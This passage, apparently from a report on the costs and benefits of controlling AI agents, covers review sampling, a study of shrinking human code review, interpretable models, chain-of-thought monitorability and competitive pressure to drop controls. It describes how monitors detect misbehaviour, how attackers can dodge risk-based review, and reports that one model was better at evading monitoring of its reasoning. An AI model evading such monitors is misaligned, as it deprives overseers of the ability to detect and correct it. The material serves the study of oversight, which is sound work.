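| Review the riskiest 10% | 1,000 | $24,000 | $1,400 | $22,600 | $1,000 |
| Automatic check | 0 | $25,000 | $2,200 | $22,800 | $300 |

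Risk-based review does well here because we assume that people can recognise the risky tenth. If that tenth contains only 20 per cent of the harmful updates, the net gain falls from $22,600 to $4,600. An attacker who learns the selection rule can also avoid review, for example by splitting one large payment into several small ones. An automatic check costs little and isn't affected by fatigue, but it may miss the same kind of harm every time.

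Random review prevents little harm directly, but it can slowly reveal what the other methods miss. At 600 updates an hour, the 5 per cent sample would turn up one harmful update about every 23 days. OpenAI combines several of these methods. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, automatic probes screen some of its agents' activity, and further reviewers examine whatever the probes flag plus a random 5 per cent of the rest.

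Software organisations have very different rules on human code review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) note in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* that guidelines from Debian and OWASP, two open-source organisations, require human review of every change. The company StrongDM tells its programming agents that people must not review the agents' code.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

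In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at the company, who made 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

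Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Part of that rise may have had causes other than AI. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month whose AI use had not changed, their preferred estimate of the gain was a factor of 1.46. The size of AI's effect is less certain than its direction, because developers chose when to start using AI and other statistical methods gave smaller estimates.

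The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the company handed much of the reviewing to software.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
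| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests also grew, which these percentages don't reflect. For every 100 in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. On the same scale, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so reviewers were doing more detailed work than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

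The reduction in human review had no obvious effect on quality. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and developers did not make an unusual number of bug fixes after AI-written changes. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may have caught little. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also could not have detected a change in very rare harms, because if one pull request in 100,000 were disastrous, the whole data set would contain about two such requests.

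Even with automated review, people remained a bottleneck. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to merging than similar-sized changes by the same developer in the same month. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The company's target, the number of merged pull requests, reflected neither the delay nor the spending.

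#### Other organisations

This company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so its gains were probably larger than most companies can expect. Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A second person reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused much of it. Among contributors classed as operators of agent fleets, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. Their rate was already low, so their habits explain part of the difference between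 them and other contributors.

AI often saves time for one person while someone else has to check the result. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most reviewers described receiving more changes, including low-effort ones from newcomers. A newcomer can generate a useless change in minutes that a volunteer then spends an hour checking.

Adding AI reviewers may not solve the problem. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and people with the heaviest loads may be the most likely to try such tools. Respondents found it more helpful when their organisation gave reviewers time and support, or when authors had to do more checking before submitting a change. The researchers recommend requiring authors to respond to an AI review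 first, which would shift some of the work back to them.

About 71 per cent of respondents also said that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. In the cost model, this amounts to risk-based review, in which software checks for common mistakes and people spend their time on those that software is less likely to detect.

### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

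Besides adding checks around a system, a developer can choose a model that people can read, which makes faults easier to find before they do harm. If readable models were always less accurate, this choice would reduce performance.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that assumption in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that simple models often predict as well as complicated ones on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or number of missed payments. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its owner keeps the method secret. Researchers found that a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant can read those rules and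 challenge them, for instance because one of them uses sex.

Rudin gives a general reason to expect that a simple model can predict about as well as a complex one. When data are noisy, many different models predict almost equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely one of them is simple. People who can read a model may also notice and correct errors in the data, which improves accuracy. This doesn't prove that a good readable model exists for every problem. Rudin acknowledges that finding one can take considerable computation and expert work, so developers may need to put in more effort even if they lose no accuracy.

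The argument is much weaker for images and language. A single pixel has no meaning comparable to "missed payments", so a short list of rules about pixels cannot recognise a tumour. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Rudin and her colleagues instead built a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of typical examples. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. But Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that ordinary image compression could lead this seemingly readable network to match parts that no person would see as similar.

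Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested the trade-off directly in language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small models in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had few connections and people could trace the computation more easily. Sparser models were easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, less than a thousandth of the number in Llama 3.3 70B.

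A bank can therefore reasonably demand a readable model for rating loan applicants from a table, but nobody can yet offer a readable model that can handle any email a supplier might send. Some tasks can be divided so that a language model does only part of the work. For example, it could copy the supplier's name, amount and account number from an invoice into a table, and a few readable rules could then determine whether to pay. The language model might still copy a number wrongly, but a clerk can check it against the invoice in seconds.

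### Paying for reasoning that people can monitor

Developers of large language models can get a more limited kind of readability from the written chain of thought. Larger models do more computation per token, so they may need fewer written steps, which would leave a monitor less to read.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares how easy models are to monitor at the same level of ability in mathematics, science and programming. The researchers trained models using amounts of computation for initial training that differed by up to a factor of a hundred. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, it used more computation per answer and was slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these disadvantages a "monitorability tax".

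These results come from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues. The paper measures monitorability by multiplying the share of cases with the behaviour in question that the monitor detects by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of misbehaviour and clears 90 per cent of harmless cases scores 0.72, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Monitors given only the model's actions and final answers did much worse than those given only its chain of thought.

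An example with invented figures shows how the tax might work. Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computation per token and writes 500 tokens, or 5,000 units in total. A smaller model uses 2 units per token but needs 4,000 tokens, or 8,000 units, which is 60 per cent more. Even if the smaller model writes each token three times as fast, it takes 2.7 times as long to finish. OpenAI left such extra time out of its comparison. The delay would matter to a customer waiting for an answer, but hardly to a company that processes invoices overnight.

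Under the cost model, if longer reasoning raised the detection rate for the database agent from 60 to 80 per cent, it would prevent another $1.00 of loss per update. The company should accept longer reasoning if the extra computation and delay cost less than $1.00 per update.

An operator may be unable to check the reasoning it pays for. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives its customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text.

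The tax may also rise. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better initial training and some design changes help models solve problems without written steps. The researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, although they call their measures imperfect. A company that needs the best model's ability would then have no smaller, easier-to-monitor model to switch to.

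Training could lower the cost of monitoring. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its answer. The reward does not depend on a monitor's verdict, so it is less likely to teach the model to fool one. The method improved monitorability in all three models that the researchers had chosen because their reasoning had become harder to monitor. If it also works on the largest commercial models, most of the cost could come once, during training, instead of with every answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning sometimes made reasoning easier to monitor as a side effect, but that this depended strongly on the training data.

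### Where control saves money

A control can also make an agent worth using. Suppose each database update saves the company $4.00 of an employee's time. Without a check, the agent causes an average loss of $5.00 per update, so the company loses $1.00 overall. Human review reduces the loss the agent causes to $2.00 and costs $1.40, leaving a gain of $0.60. With the automatic check from the table, the gain is $1.28. A manager who counted only the cost of the check would wrongly conclude that it made the agent less profitable.

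The form of control matters as much as the amount. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports, from surveys of software organisations, that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board released changes more slowly, yet their changes failed just as often. The fastest teams also tended to have fewer failures, and relied more on automated tests and review by close colleagues. These are correlations, and organisations with fragile software may be more likely to set up approval boards. Still, they are evidence against assuming that slower approval is automatically safer. An outside board may know too little about a change to find its faults.

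Interventions can also reveal how to improve the system. In Herrmann's example, an AI system warns a factory to replace a pump. An operator with a spare at hand might ignore the warning to see how long the pump lasts. If the warnings come too early, she can raise the threshold and stop replacing good pumps. Herrmann also cautions that people who distrust a system too much make needless checks and worsen the operation's performance. His argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how much a factory would save by adjusting the threshold.

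### Competition between developers

Even when control is good for an industry, a single company may lose by paying for it. Suppose two developers both maintain strict controls. If one drops them, it can sell a faster and cheaper product and take some of the other's customers. If both drop them, neither gains customers and both have more accidents.

| | B keeps its controls | B drops its controls |
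|---|---|---|
| A keeps its controls | A earns $10m, B earns $10m | A earns $6m, B earns $13m |
| A drops its controls | A earns $13m, B earns $6m | A earns $8m, B earns $8m |

Companies A and B each earn more by dropping their controls, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop them, and each earns $8 million instead of $10 million. A rule that binds both companies would prevent this loss, so a developer can sincerely ask for regulation while cutting its own controls.

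*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a more extreme case, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI system and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger can increase with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also increases when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks, whereas one that cannot tell may be more careful.

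The main assumption in both models is that control puts a company at a disadvantage. If customers refused to buy from a developer without strict controls, dropping them might earn a company $9 million instead of $13 million, and both companies would keep them. Banks and hospitals have reasons to refuse, because they answer to regulators and bear some of the losses themselves. But customers can reward good controls only if they can tell them apart from advertising, which requires records and audits they can trust. People who might be harmed but are not customers cannot press for controls by refusing to buy.

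Pressure to reduce the costs of control is likely to affect reasoning that people can monitor, since written steps take time and computation. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion article, argues that models which disclose less of their reasoning could be cheaper and more powerful, and that OpenAI began a dangerous race by releasing GPT-6 Astra. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, had asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring, but developers face no penalty for ignoring that request.

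OpenAI's conduct since then is mixed evidence. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its safety requirements slow its releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so it has accepted some commercial cost, although only after serious incidents. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning, according to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Competition would explain that decision, but so would the technical trend OpenAI's researchers describe, in which more capable models become harder to monitor even if nobody is trying to save money.

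A rule could remove part of the pressure by requiring every developer to meet a minimum level of monitorability, as measured by an outside evaluator. All developers would then bear the monitorability tax, so none would lose customers to a competitor that avoided it. But the rule would need to cover all the serious competitors. If it applied in only one country, developers there would still face the payoffs in the table when competing with companies abroad.
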